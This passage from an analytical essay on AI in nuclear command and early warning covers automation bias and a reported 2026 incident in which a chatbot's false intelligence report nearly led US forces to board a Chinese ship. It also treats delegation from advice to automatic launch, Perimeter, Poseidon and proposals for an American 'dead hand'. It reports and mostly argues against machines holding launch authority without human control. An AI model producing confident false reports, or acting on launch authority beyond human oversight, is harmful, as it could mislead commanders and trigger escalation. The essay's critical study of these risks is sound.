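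With enough experience, officers' expectations of a system come to match its performance, which Horowitz calls calibration. They then know which kinds of output to believe and which to check. But perfect calibration may not be safest. Horowitz suggests that slight distrust of an effective missile-warning algorithm could help guard against automation bias.

A change in how much officers trust the software can matter as much as a change in the software itself. Suppose that officers using the earlier illustrative classifier, which raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, act on only 1 false alarm in 100. A second centre has a classifier that raises a hundredth as many false alarms, but its officers act on every one. Each centre would act on a false alarm about once in 270 years. A rival that had tested both classifiers but knew nothing about the officers would wrongly conclude that the second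 centre was a hundred times less likely to act on a false alarm.

The first centre is safer from false alarms, but if its officers cannot tell real alarms from false ones, they will also ignore 99 in 100 real alarms. Suppose their commander, frustrated by this and encouraged by enthusiastic reports about AI, orders them to act on every alarm. With the same software, they will now act on a false alarm about once every three years.

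To predict how its opponent would respond to an alarm, a rival therefore has to guess whether the opponent trusts its AI too much, too little or about as much as it should. Most of the visible evidence is ambiguous. A state that buys more AI for its warning centres may be overconfident, or it may have tested the software thoroughly and found that it works. If it withdraws a system, it may have lost faith in a good product or correctly rejected a bad one. To distinguish these cases, a rival would need to know both how well the system performs and how well its users think it performs.

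Reliance on AI may vary within a state. Horowitz notes that people and organisations differ according to their experience. An intelligence agency might be enthusiastic about its language models while a missile-warning centre refuses to use them. An estimate of reliance can also go out of date quickly, since one embarrassing accident could make an overconfident organisation distrustful within days.

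Horowitz presents the three periods as a conceptual model, not a measured pattern. Some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a period of inflated expectations. He also says there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. The model is useful mainly as a warning that a state's reliance on AI may not rise steadily as its software improves.

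### Relying on AI without knowing it

Shanahan considers automating launch authority a grave risk, but one that is well understood and relatively easy to prohibit. He also thinks AI is all but certain to spread through the intelligence and conventional military systems around nuclear command, where leaders could come to rely on it without knowing it was there.

Something like this reportedly happened in the US military in spring 2026, though it did not involve nuclear forces. According to Lillis and Cohen's CNN exclusive, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), an intelligence report that circulated during the war with Iran said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began preparing to intercept the ship.

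Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarizes CNN's account of where the intelligence report came from. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on both public sources and classified signals intelligence, but its answer about what the ship carried was wrong. The analyst went back to AI to write up that answer in the usual format for intelligence reports.

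Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and stopped the operation. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

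This account depends on four anonymous sources. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, and that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Keating adds that the public does not know exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how officials found the error. The remark about starting a war is one person's opinion. The Maritime Executive made the more modest claim that boarding the ship would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident.

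If the account is right, the two tests of reliance give opposite results. The aircraft and boarding teams could have operated without the chatbot. But the decision depended on it almost entirely, because without its answer there would presumably have been no report and no operation. No machine had the authority to act at any point. The chatbot's answer could affect the ship only through the actions of an analyst, several commanders and an armed boarding team.

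Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it, better than the commanders, who apparently did not know at first that AI had produced the finding. The commanders trusted a colleague's report in a familiar format, as they would have before chatbots existed. Training them to be sceptical of algorithms would not have protected them unless someone had told them an algorithm was involved.

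Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution and was once an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who never questioned where their data came from. In her view, AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment while knowing less about its sources.

The US government may not know how common such cases are. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before. Schuler reports that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released in January 2026, is meant to make the US military an "AI-first" force. A foreign government trying to estimate how much the US relies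 on AI would be looking for a figure that the US government itself may not have.

China would also have struggled to interpret the boarding. Chinese officials who knew what was on the ship would have known that the accusation was false. When armed Americans seized the ship, those officials could reasonably have taken the accusation for a pretext. If Washington had then blamed a chatbot, its explanation would have sounded like an excuse, even though it was true.

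In this case, officials had time to re-examine the report before anyone boarded the ship. Shanahan warns that in a real nuclear crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence behind a recommendation. For example, a false report that a rival was moving warheads to its missile bases might reach a leader who had only minutes to respond to an apparent launch.

### Misjudging a rival's reliance

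A government that overestimates its rival's reliance on AI might assume that disrupting that AI would leave the rival unable to detect an attack or organise retaliation. But if the rival's officers could fall back on radar, telephones and paper plans, they could still retaliate, and the disruption would have warned them that an attack might be coming.

A government that overestimates its rival's reliance on AI could also become too afraid of the rival's false alarms. That fear would do little harm if it only led the government to cancel a missile test. But leaders who believe the rival will act on any alarm may put their own forces on alert, or consider striking before the rival makes a mistake. They might also dismiss a deliberate warning as a computer error. If the rival moved its missile launchers out of their bases to show resolve, and the government assumed a faulty algorithm had ordered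 the move, the signal would fail and the rival might feel it had to act more drastically.

Underestimating reliance creates different dangers. A government might go ahead with a large missile exercise because it expects the rival's officers to check any alarm against other evidence. If those officers had stopped checking, the exercise could trigger a nuclear alert. In a conventional war, a government might escalate inadvertently by disabling a data-processing system that it considers unimportant. The rival's warning officers could lose their main picture of events and assume that a nuclear attack had begun.

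A state could also mistake a machine's error for its adversary's policy. The ship incident would have been an example if the boarding had gone ahead and Beijing had assumed American officials had checked the evidence themselves.

Governments may be inclined to distrust a rival's AI systems. Players in the 2023 tabletop exercise quickly began to worry that the adversary's AI was at least as biased as their own, and that the adversary would skip tests to deploy it sooner. Some players also proposed telling the adversary that their own systems were still in research and development. If the adversary had believed this and the players had later begun to follow their AI's advice, the adversary would have underestimated how much they relied on it.

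Interference with an AI system can also change how much the adversary relies on it. The players feared that someone had corrupted their data, and that leaders who lost confidence in a system might distrust it when it was right and trust it when it was wrong. Officers who suspected tampering might stop believing a program they had depended on hours earlier, so an attacker's estimate of their reliance could become wrong as soon as the operation began.

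A cautious government would therefore vary its estimate of the rival's reliance on AI according to the decision it faces. When planning an exercise, it would assume that the rival's officers believe whatever their software reports. When considering an attack, it would assume that they can manage without the software. These assumptions contradict each other, but both favour restraint. The danger is that military planners will do the reverse, assuming that the officers doubt the software when the planners want to hold an exercise, and that the officers depend on it when the planners want an attack to work.

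## How much decision authority machines hold

The chatbot that prompted the near-boarding of the Chinese ship had influence but no authority. When a state delegates authority to a machine or a junior officer, the amount it delegates depends as much on the conditions for acting as on the action itself. An officer who may launch missiles if Moscow is destroyed has less authority than one who may launch them after losing contact with Moscow, because communications fail far more often than cities are destroyed.

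### From advice to automatic launch

A book reviewed by the Arms Control Association describes the delegation of nuclear decisions to machines as a continuum, although public debate often reduces it to whether a machine can launch nuclear weapons. The table lists five arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the machine does | Who can still stop a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Displays an assessment or an option | The leader, by not giving an order |
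| Recommendation with a veto | Acts after a set time unless someone objects | Anyone with a veto who notices in time |
| Conditional transfer | Passes launch authority to a subordinate when certain conditions hold | The subordinate |
| Automatic transmission | Delivers an order that a person has given | The crews who receive it, if the launch needs them |
| Automatic launch | Fires the weapons when certain conditions hold | Nobody, unless someone can switch the system off |

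A veto is a weaker safeguard than a human in the loop, because the machine goes ahead unless a person objects. If the officer who holds the veto is dead or cut off, the machine can still launch, which it could not do if it needed the officer's approval.

Automatic transmission of launch orders leaves much less judgement to machines, because a person has already decided. The US Strategic Air Command brought such a system into service in 1968. A person had to start it, but it could then deliver a launch order even if the command centres were gone, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019). The Soviet equivalent needed 13 seconds to carry a decision from Moscow to every launch site, according to Colonel-General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces. That leaves almost no time to recall a mistaken order. Korobushin's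 account appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews for the Pentagon.

A state may divide launch authority differently at different levels of alert. The website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019) describes the Soviet system, drawing partly on notes by Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the government commission that ran the arms industry. When early warning detected an attack, the leaders could issue a "preliminary command". It raised the readiness of the nuclear forces and made a launch physically possible, presumably by removing some of the locks. It also authorized the military to retaliate if further conditions were met, including confirmed nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and, probably, a loss of contact with the leadership.

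The officers gained the authority and the means to launch only after the preliminary command, and even then only subject to the conditions. A Soviet official who said in peacetime that only the leadership could order a launch would have been telling the truth, but an American planner who relied on that statement in a crisis could have made a fatal mistake.

### How Perimeter would have worked

Perimeter, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand", is the best-known case of a state giving machines a role in launching nuclear weapons. Soviet engineers devised it in the 1970s so that a surprise attack on the leadership could not prevent retaliation. Accounts differ, but most of them describe roughly this sequence:

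1. In a crisis, the leaders or the General Staff, the highest military body, switch the system on.
2. Sensors look for the light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors detect an explosion, the system checks whether it is still in contact with the General Staff.
4. If there is no contact and no order to halt, launch authority passes to duty officers in a protected bunker. The waiting period is somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour.
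5. The officers launch command rockets, which carry radio transmitters. As the rockets fly over the country, they broadcast launch codes to the nuclear missiles below.

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, gives more detail on the first and last steps, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. The General Staff would activate a radio station near Moscow by sending it part of the codes that unlocked the missiles. The station could then send a complete launch order to the command rockets, some 600 miles away. During a flight of about 30 minutes, the rockets would signal directly to missiles in silos and on trucks, which would fire without help from their crews.

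The Soviet Union tested this chain on 13 November 1984. The radio station ordered the launch of a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to a long-range missile, which left its silo and flew towards the Kamchatka peninsula. US intelligence tracked both missiles, which took off 40 minutes apart, and the event looked like an ordinary test.

### What the witnesses disagree about

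The main dispute is whether a person would have decided anything at the fourth step. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that a human would have made the final decision. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) also describes authority passing to a lower-level official. In Blair's version, a small team had to carry out mechanical procedures, but the equipment formed and sent the order. The team might have been able to stop a launch by refusing to carry out those procedures, but it would not have been asked whether to launch.

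Two Soviet insiders contradicted each other even more directly. In December 1992, Korobushin told his American interviewer that a system was in place that would launch all the remaining missiles with no need for anyone to push a button. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake might trigger it, Korobushin replied that the system was off and that the military would activate it only in a crisis.

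Nine months later the same interviewer spoke to Viktor Surikov, who had worked on Soviet missiles for more than 30 years. Surikov said that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger and that two senior officials had approved it. According to Surikov, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the Chief of the General Staff, then rejected the design on Korobushin's advice, and the trigger "was never realized". Korobushin was the general who had earlier told the Americans that the system existed.

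Both men may have been partly right. Horowitz and colleagues note that it is unclear whether such denials concern the whole system or only a fully automatic version. The Soviet Union may have built the bunker and the command rockets but left out the automatic trigger, so that duty officers would decide whether to launch. This would fit the most common account of Perimeter, though not Korobushin's remark about the button. The 1984 test does not show who or what would make the decision, because a command rocket flies the same way whether a sensor or an officer sets it off.

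Testimony from Vitalii Kataev, a former official in the Communist Party's Central Committee, suggests another source of confusion. *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010) summarizes him as saying that leaders could also launch the command rockets themselves if they detected an attack and had no time for normal procedures. The sensors took control only after leaders had unblocked them. Witnesses could therefore disagree about whether people or sensors would launch the rockets, even if they were all telling the truth.

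All of this depends heavily on memory. Hines and colleagues warn that their interview records range from transcripts to summaries they wrote from memory. The records for Korobushin and Surikov are both summaries based on notes.

The insiders also disagreed about what would have justified a launch. According to Khromov, the Soviet Union never relied on launching on warning and would have waited for nuclear explosions on its territory. Korobushin said his main objective had been a system that could launch as soon as it detected enemy launches. Surikov said the basic posture was to strike first, because well-informed leaders doubted that their forces could absorb an attack and still respond effectively.

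If Khromov was right, the false satellite alarm of September 1983 could not by itself have led to a launch, whatever Petrov had reported. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* therefore describes that night as less dangerous than people usually believe. Korobushin's and Surikov's accounts are less reassuring.

Outsiders learned about Perimeter late. The Pentagon's interviewers heard of it from Korobushin eight years after the 1984 test, and Blair described it in the *New York Times* in October 1993. The interviews became public only when the National Security Archive (2009) released them, and *Wired* published an article on Perimeter by Nicholas Thompson later that month. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) called the article a "public unveiling", although Blair's had appeared 16 years earlier.

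Perimeter's present condition is uncertain. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was modernizing it and keeping it on combat alert, and Thompson's sources said in 2009 that it was still operating. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, mentions media claims that Perimeter now uses AI. The significance of such a claim depends on which part of the system uses AI. The change would be modest if AI helped to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, but very large if it judged whether the leaders were still alive.

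### Poseidon and autonomy after release

Perimeter automates steps that come before a launch. With Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, the autonomy is in the weapon itself, which SIPRI notes will reportedly operate on its own once deployed. Putin confirmed the project in March 2018 and presented it as a response to American missile defences.

At its reported top speed of 70 knots, Poseidon would need more than a day and a half to reach New York. A ballistic missile also steers itself after launch, but it reaches its target in about half an hour. Horowitz and colleagues worry that Poseidon's long travel time could complicate efforts to end a war. Two governments might agree to a ceasefire while the weapon was still on its way. Its operators might call it back if they could send it new instructions, but an enemy might also be able to interfere with the communications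 link.

It is unclear how much Poseidon could decide on its own. One Russian source suggested that it might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton disputes this and expects it to run simple, reliable software and take a fairly direct route. As of 2019, Horowitz and colleagues had found no evidence that Poseidon could choose its own target.

The danger would be greater if Russia could station Poseidon near an enemy coast for years, which *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises as a theoretical possibility. Releasing the weapon would then no longer amount to a decision to attack, because a later signal or the weapon's own software would have to start the attack. Horowitz and colleagues see the same problem with any uncrewed aircraft or submarine that patrols with nuclear weapons. No one on board could correct a fault, and communications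 can fail. In 2011, for example, a US stealth drone came down in Iran.

American officers have been wary of such patrols. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said of the new B-21 bomber, "I like the man in the loop". A Russian air force general, by contrast, said in 2012 that Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s.

Putin announced in October 2025 that Russia had successfully tested Poseidon, but in spring 2026 Horowitz still described controversy over whether the system exists and, if it does, how close it is to deployment.

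### Generals with launch authority

Uncertainty about who can start a nuclear war is older than AI. In predelegation, a leader authorizes subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions. Schwartz and Horowitz write that US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances.

According to Blair, American commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with the national authorities and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter's conditions are much the same, but it uses sensors where the American arrangement relied on officers. Blair traced versions of the arrangement from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s, but in 1993 he could only presume that it was still in force.

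A Soviet planner considering killing the president would have needed to know how many commanders held this authority, where they were and what they would count as a loss of contact. Even with a copy of the president's instructions, he could not have known whether a particular general would obey them.

Authority also differs from physical ability. Blair wrote that both militaries held all the codes they needed to launch a nuclear attack, though many people believed neither could launch without codes from its president. An officer might therefore be able to launch without permission or, in other systems, have permission but lack a code.

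A state's beliefs about its adversary's command system could influence what it built itself. Korobushin believed that American airborne command posts used a recording of the president's voice to activate launch commands, and he described a Soviet system of 1977 as similar and better. He gave no evidence in the interview for his belief about the American posts. If he was mistaken, the Soviet Union may have built part of its command system to match an American system that did not exist.

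### What a machine adds

A person ordered to launch nuclear weapons can hesitate. During a Soviet exercise in 1972, Leonid Brezhnev trembled when he was asked to press a launch button, and he asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise, according to generals quoted by the National Security Archive. A commander with predelegated authority might also hesitate, or make another telephone call. This makes retaliation less certain, but it adds a chance to stop a launch based on a false alarm. An automatic system applies its conditions as its designers wrote them, even in situations they did not foresee.

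Requiring several conditions makes an accident less likely, though perhaps by less than it seems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on any day when a Perimeter-like system is active, its sensors have a 1 in 10,000 chance of falsely detecting a nuclear explosion, and that contact with the leaders fails on 1 day in 1,000. If the two faults are independent, both will happen on the same day only once in 10 million active days.

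But one event could cause both failures. A heavy conventional attack on the capital might shake the seismic sensors and cut the cables to the General Staff. If contact fails in 1 out of 10 cases when the sensors are wrong, the combined risk rises a hundredfold, to 1 in 100,000. The leaders would also have switched the system on only in a crisis, when such events are most likely. An officer in the bunker might realize that conventional bombing was the cause, but a machine could identify it only if its designers had planned for that possibility.

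In most accounts of Perimeter, the sensors measured physical effects, and an engineer could state the rule for each in a sentence. Machine learning would add a further problem, because a model might instead estimate from many kinds of data whether an attack was under way. A state could then fully understand the authority it had delegated, "launch if we are under attack", without knowing when the model would classify events as an attack.

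Changes in delegation would also be harder to see with machines than with people. Predelegation to people requires orders, training and exercises, and some of the people involved eventually talk, as Korobushin and Surikov did. But a state might turn a machine's recommendation into an automatic action by changing a few lines of software. Horowitz and colleagues note that even a state that wanted others to know it had automated its response would struggle to prove it before a crisis.

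Software has no political ambitions, and a simple rule could be easier to predict than a frightened general. But to benefit from that predictability, a rival would need to know the rule and whether the system is switched on.

### Why leaders would give up control

Soviet leaders from Brezhnev onwards feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes, according to *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, an introduction to the book *The Dead Hand*. Perimeter would have ensured retaliation after their deaths. It is less obvious why they kept it secret, since a system cannot deter an enemy that doesn't know about it.

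One explanation is that Perimeter was meant to influence the Soviet leaders themselves. Horowitz and colleagues cite former Soviet officers who said it was intended to relieve the pressure to use the missiles before losing them. Leaders who received an ambiguous warning could activate the system and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* similarly explains that the preliminary command let leaders put off any irreversible decision until they had reliable confirmation of an attack.

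Delegation could therefore have made a mistaken launch less likely by giving leaders a reason to wait. This benefit depended on leaders trusting the system, and on the system not misfiring once they had switched it on. Delegation also did not reassure the United States at the time, because American officials did not know that Soviet leaders had this alternative to launching quickly.

Some leaders may also distrust their own forces. Horowitz argues that an autocrat might automate part of the launch process so that soldiers who secretly opposed the regime could not disobey an order. But the same autocrat might dislike handing power to a machine, so the type of government is not enough to predict how much a state would automate.

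Faster warfare could also lead governments to delegate authority in advance or to launch on warning. Horowitz expects that they may fear losing an AI-enabled conventional war before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. But armed forces want full control of their most destructive weapons, and political leaders generally want to keep their options open.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

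Lowther and McGiffin (2019) made the most prominent American case for automation in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They argued that the United States had designed its command system for missiles launched from deep inside the Soviet Union, which would have left time to react. They thought hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and military AI could leave a president too little time to make a considered decision and send out the orders. They proposed an AI-enabled command system with "an automated strategic response" (quoted in Tangermann, *Air Force-Affiliated Researchers Want to Let AI Launch Nukes*).

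Lowther and McGiffin returned to the idea five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024). They said it was unknown whether the existing system would let a president make a timely and accurate decision to retaliate, and described their earlier proposal as a partial remedy.

The reaction was hostile. In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) described the plan as giving AI control over the launch button. O'Brien (2019) argued in *Whither Skynet?* that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". Shanahan does not address the proposal directly, but he holds that only human leaders should make launch decisions, a position Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed in 2024.

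Lowther and McGiffin identify a real problem. A president with only a few minutes to decide could also make a terrible mistake, so keeping the current system is risky too. But a shortage of time does not necessarily call for an automated response. Horowitz suggests that software able to recognize a launch sooner could give the president more time to think. Such software would bring risks of false alarms and automation bias, but a person would still make the decision.

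An automated response that began before enemy missiles landed would have to rely on warning data, which produced false alarms in 1980 and 1983. Waiting for nuclear explosions, as most accounts say Perimeter would have done, would provide much better evidence of an attack. But shorter flight times would then be a weaker argument for automation, and the United States already has submarines that can retaliate after an attack.

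The software might not be good enough for either task. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues judged machine learning too immature to operate independently in nuclear forces, partly because an enemy could corrupt a model's training data. AI has improved a lot since then, but there are still no real attacks to test it on.

### Would a secure state automate?

Horowitz argues that states are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI when they are confident of their second-strike capability. A government that expects enough of its weapons to survive an attack can wait, check the evidence and leave the decision to people. Automating its response would bring little benefit and add a risk of accidents. Automation offers more to a government that fears losing its leaders or its whole arsenal in the first hour.

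This could explain why senior US officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the core of nuclear command, while Russia, which sees its conventional forces as inferior, has explored uncrewed nuclear weapons. By the same reasoning, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted by automation than a state with a large, well-protected arsenal. Horowitz presents this as a tendency, all else being equal, and says the evidence to test it will come only in the years ahead.

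The argument is harder to apply to a single state, because it depends on the confidence of that state's leaders, which can differ greatly from what an outsider would infer from their arsenal. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that Soviet leaders felt insecure even when they had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Almost all the interviewees believed that the Americans were preparing to strike first. An American analyst who counted Soviet missiles might have concluded that Moscow had little need for a dead hand.

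Even a state that is confident its arsenal would survive an attack may have reason to delegate launch authority, because its president could be killed or cut off before giving an order. The United States kept some form of predelegation for decades, including years when it had missile submarines at sea.

Insecurity may tempt a government to automate, but it does not determine whether the government does so. Surikov said Soviet leaders doubted that their forces could ride out an attack, and Horowitz would expect interest in automation to be strongest under that condition. Soviet engineers designed an automatic trigger, and senior officials approved it. But if Surikov's account is correct, a marshal then cancelled it on the advice of one general, which outsiders could not have predicted by estimating how insecure Soviet leaders felt.

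## What outsiders can find out about each state

Most of what Americans learned about Perimeter came from Russians who chose to talk. A government cannot count on that, so it must rely mainly on what it can observe, collect or read without its rival's cooperation.

These methods work fairly well on bombs and missiles. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first nuclear weapon in August 1949, American aircraft picked up radioactive particles. Even then, some analysts thought the particles might have come from an accident, and President Truman apparently doubted for years that the Soviets had the bomb. Ankit Panda, a nuclear analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, recalls the case in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) and expects that news of a major AI breakthrough could take longer to spread. A new warning algorithm would be a far smaller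 development than that and would leave even less to detect.

### Why software is hard to observe

Analysts can estimate the size of a country's nuclear arsenal, but nobody can make a similar estimate of the AI in its warning centres. Arsenal estimates rely partly on satellite images, which show most of the silos, garrisons, vehicles and test ranges that a missile force needs. An October 2025 commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, gave figures of about 600 warheads for China, 3,700 for the United States and 4,309 for Russia.

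Software has no visible signature. If a warning centre replaces its rule-based software with a learned classifier, its buildings, antennas and satellites stay the same. Large data centres are visible from orbit, but a photograph does not show whether the computers inside are analysing radar tracks or doing unrelated work. A program that only sorts missile tracks might not need a data centre.

Software also changes faster than intelligence agencies can study it, so a spy's accurate report might be out of date before anyone reads it. A state needs years to build a field of silos, but it can copy a program to all its command posts in a day and replace it the following week.

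A program can also be put to a new use without being changed. The Federation of American Scientists recommends fresh reviews and tests to stop tools meant for support work from gradually being used for more sensitive decisions. An outsider would have little chance of noticing this shift, because it might only involve a commander starting to consult a display that only maintenance staff had used before.

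A state may also leave a system switched off until a crisis, as Soviet officers said they did with Perimeter. Satellites can often detect mobile missile launchers leaving their bases when a state raises its alert level, but turning on a program involves no movement for them to detect. Years of peacetime observation would therefore reveal only the peacetime settings. A state might require human approval in peacetime but drop the requirement once war seemed likely.

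### What indirect signs can show

Outsiders cannot see the software, so they look for evidence of it in what a state buys, writes, rehearses and says. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the danger of a particular use of AI depends partly on the role of humans and on whether the AI becomes a single point of failure. These are largely questions of how much a state delegates to AI and how far it relies on it, and outsiders have only weak evidence about either.

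| Sign | What it mainly bears on | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Function, in outline | Many projects never enter service |
| Technical publications | Function | Researchers often describe what they would like to build |
| Exercises | Reliance | Units may rehearse differently when they expect to be watched |
| Staffing | Reliance | Budgets and recruitment problems also change staff numbers |
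| Doctrine | Delegation, and motives for reliance | It describes what a state wants, and may be deliberately vague |
| Officials' statements | Delegation | Officials may want to impress or reassure, or may not know |

Procurement notices can show what data a system would take in and what it is supposed to produce, but seldom how often it fails. Technical papers can add details of the method, but a paper on recognizing missiles does not show that the armed forces of the author's country use that method.

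Exercises would be the best evidence of reliance if outsiders could see enough of them. A staff that regularly practises with its software switched off can probably manage without it. Staffing offers another clue. If a state cut watch officers, as Horowitz fears, a rival might notice in unit records or job advertisements. Officers' ages might matter too. In exercises described in Saltini's *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023), younger participants were especially inclined to trust AI's output. But many participants preferred traditional systems for both early warning and data analysis, so an analyst who assumed that a team with AI used it would often have been wrong.

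A state's nuclear doctrine can indicate what it would want from AI. Saltini reasons that a state that promises never to use nuclear weapons first would want AI mainly to detect an attack and make retaliation effective, while a state that might strike first could also want it for rapid planning. Both kinds of state would want better early warning, however, so outsiders could not tell them apart by whether they bought a warning system.

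These signs are weak evidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival has put a classifier in its warning centre. If it has, there is a 30% chance that a related contract will become public. If it has not, the chance is still 20%, because some projects fail or serve other purposes. Finding such a contract should raise the analyst's estimate only from 50% to 60%, and finding none should lower it only to about 47%.

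Satellite images provide much stronger evidence about silos. If satellites would spot a new silo field 95% of the time and mistake something else for one only 1% of the time, a sighting would raise the estimated probability that a state has built one from 50% to 99%. An image showing no silo field would lower it to about 5%. Analysts can therefore be fairly confident that a state has not built silos if images show none, but they can infer very little from a lack of public evidence that it has installed an algorithm.

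Three weak but independent signs, each as informative as the contract, would together raise the estimate from 50% to about 77%. But if a contract, a magazine article and a general's speech all come from one publicity campaign, they should count as a single sign, and the estimate should rise only to about 60%.

### How open the five largest programmes are

Saltini's study for the European Leadership Network is one of the broadest public surveys of AI in nuclear forces. She commissioned reviews of the literature on China, France, Russia and Britain, searched American sources herself, and sorted the findings into five functions: early warning, surveillance, decision support, targeting and communications. For each function, she recorded whether official sources or only outside experts had discussed a use for AI.

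She found official sources on all five functions for the United States and France, on three for Britain and China, and on none for Russia. These counts reflect how much each government publishes about military AI more than how open it is about nuclear weapons. French officials, for example, discuss AI in many military roles but almost never in connection with the nuclear force. Most of the entries also describe how AI might be useful rather than what a state has installed.

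The evidence on each country therefore needs sorting into confirmed uses, stated plans and outside inference. A use counts as confirmed here if officials, or people who have worked closely with the system, say it is already in service. Stated plans come from governments and their contractors. Everything else is outside inference, even when it comes from experts.

### The United States

The best public evidence of machine learning in American nuclear planning comes from an early 2026 essay for the Federation of American Scientists by Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the Joint Staff. Long wrote that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses machine learning for much of its initial processing of satellite images, because there are too many for people to handle alone. Military planners use these images to choose targets for nuclear and conventional weapons.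 Long also wrote that the processing of infrared and radar warning data is highly automated, though that automation need not involve machine learning.

Shanahan, by contrast, had seen no evidence in 2025 that any state even intended to put AI directly into NC3. The two former officers of the Pentagon's nuclear and AI bureaucracies may disagree less about the facts than about what nuclear command includes. Long counts planning as part of it, including the choice of targets, while Shanahan treats intelligence analysis as a separate system that feeds into it. Outsiders could form very different pictures of American practice depending on which of the two they read.

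In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI to support intelligence and planning in the war with Iran. Work on nuclear uses continued, and Scharre and Depp gave the example of AI to protect nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) against cyberattack.

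Their judgement is about the priorities of a very large department, so a small part of it could still be doing serious work. Three months later, the Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data. In November 2026, Agahi still described better processing and verification of warning data as something AI could bring, alongside the existing semi-automated systems.

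Outsiders can also infer a state's likely aims. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organization CNA for the State Department, lists the goals most likely to guide American uses of AI. These include earlier warning, faster transmission of the president's orders, better missile defence and more effective counterforce strikes, for instance by tracking mobile targets. The research ended in February 2022, before the public release of ChatGPT, so it is better evidence of long-standing American aims than of current technology.

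Even the United States now gives foreign analysts one fewer regular policy document in which they might look for changes in the role of AI. Every administration since 1994 had set out its nuclear policy in a Nuclear Posture Review, but President Trump decided to skip one in his second term, according to RSIS. His administration's AI Action Plan does not discuss nuclear command.

### Russia

Officials have confirmed almost nothing about modern AI in Russia's nuclear command. Russia inherited automated systems for warning, missile defence and command from the Soviet Union, including Perimeter, but public sources do not establish whether any of them use machine learning. The closest thing to evidence of current use comes from Russian experts who, according to Saltini, described AI as already helping to guard fixed and mobile sites, watch patrol routes and support day-to-day military decisions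 as of 2023. They did not show that AI influenced launch decisions.

Russia's stated ambitions are easier to find. In 2021 a group of experts at a Defence Ministry research centre said that decisions on using strategic nuclear forces should be supported by analysis of the changing situation, "definitely using AI as a tool", but that officials should make the final decision. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) quotes this statement and several by Russian leaders. In December 2022 Putin told a meeting of defence officials that AI should be part of military decision-making at every level, and in February 2024 he approved a new national AI strategy to 2030.

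The 2021 statement is unusually useful because it explicitly mentions nuclear forces and bears on both how far they rely on AI and what machines may decide. But it came from researchers at a ministry, which may never adopt what they recommend. Putin's remarks carry more authority but are too general to show what he wants from AI in nuclear command.

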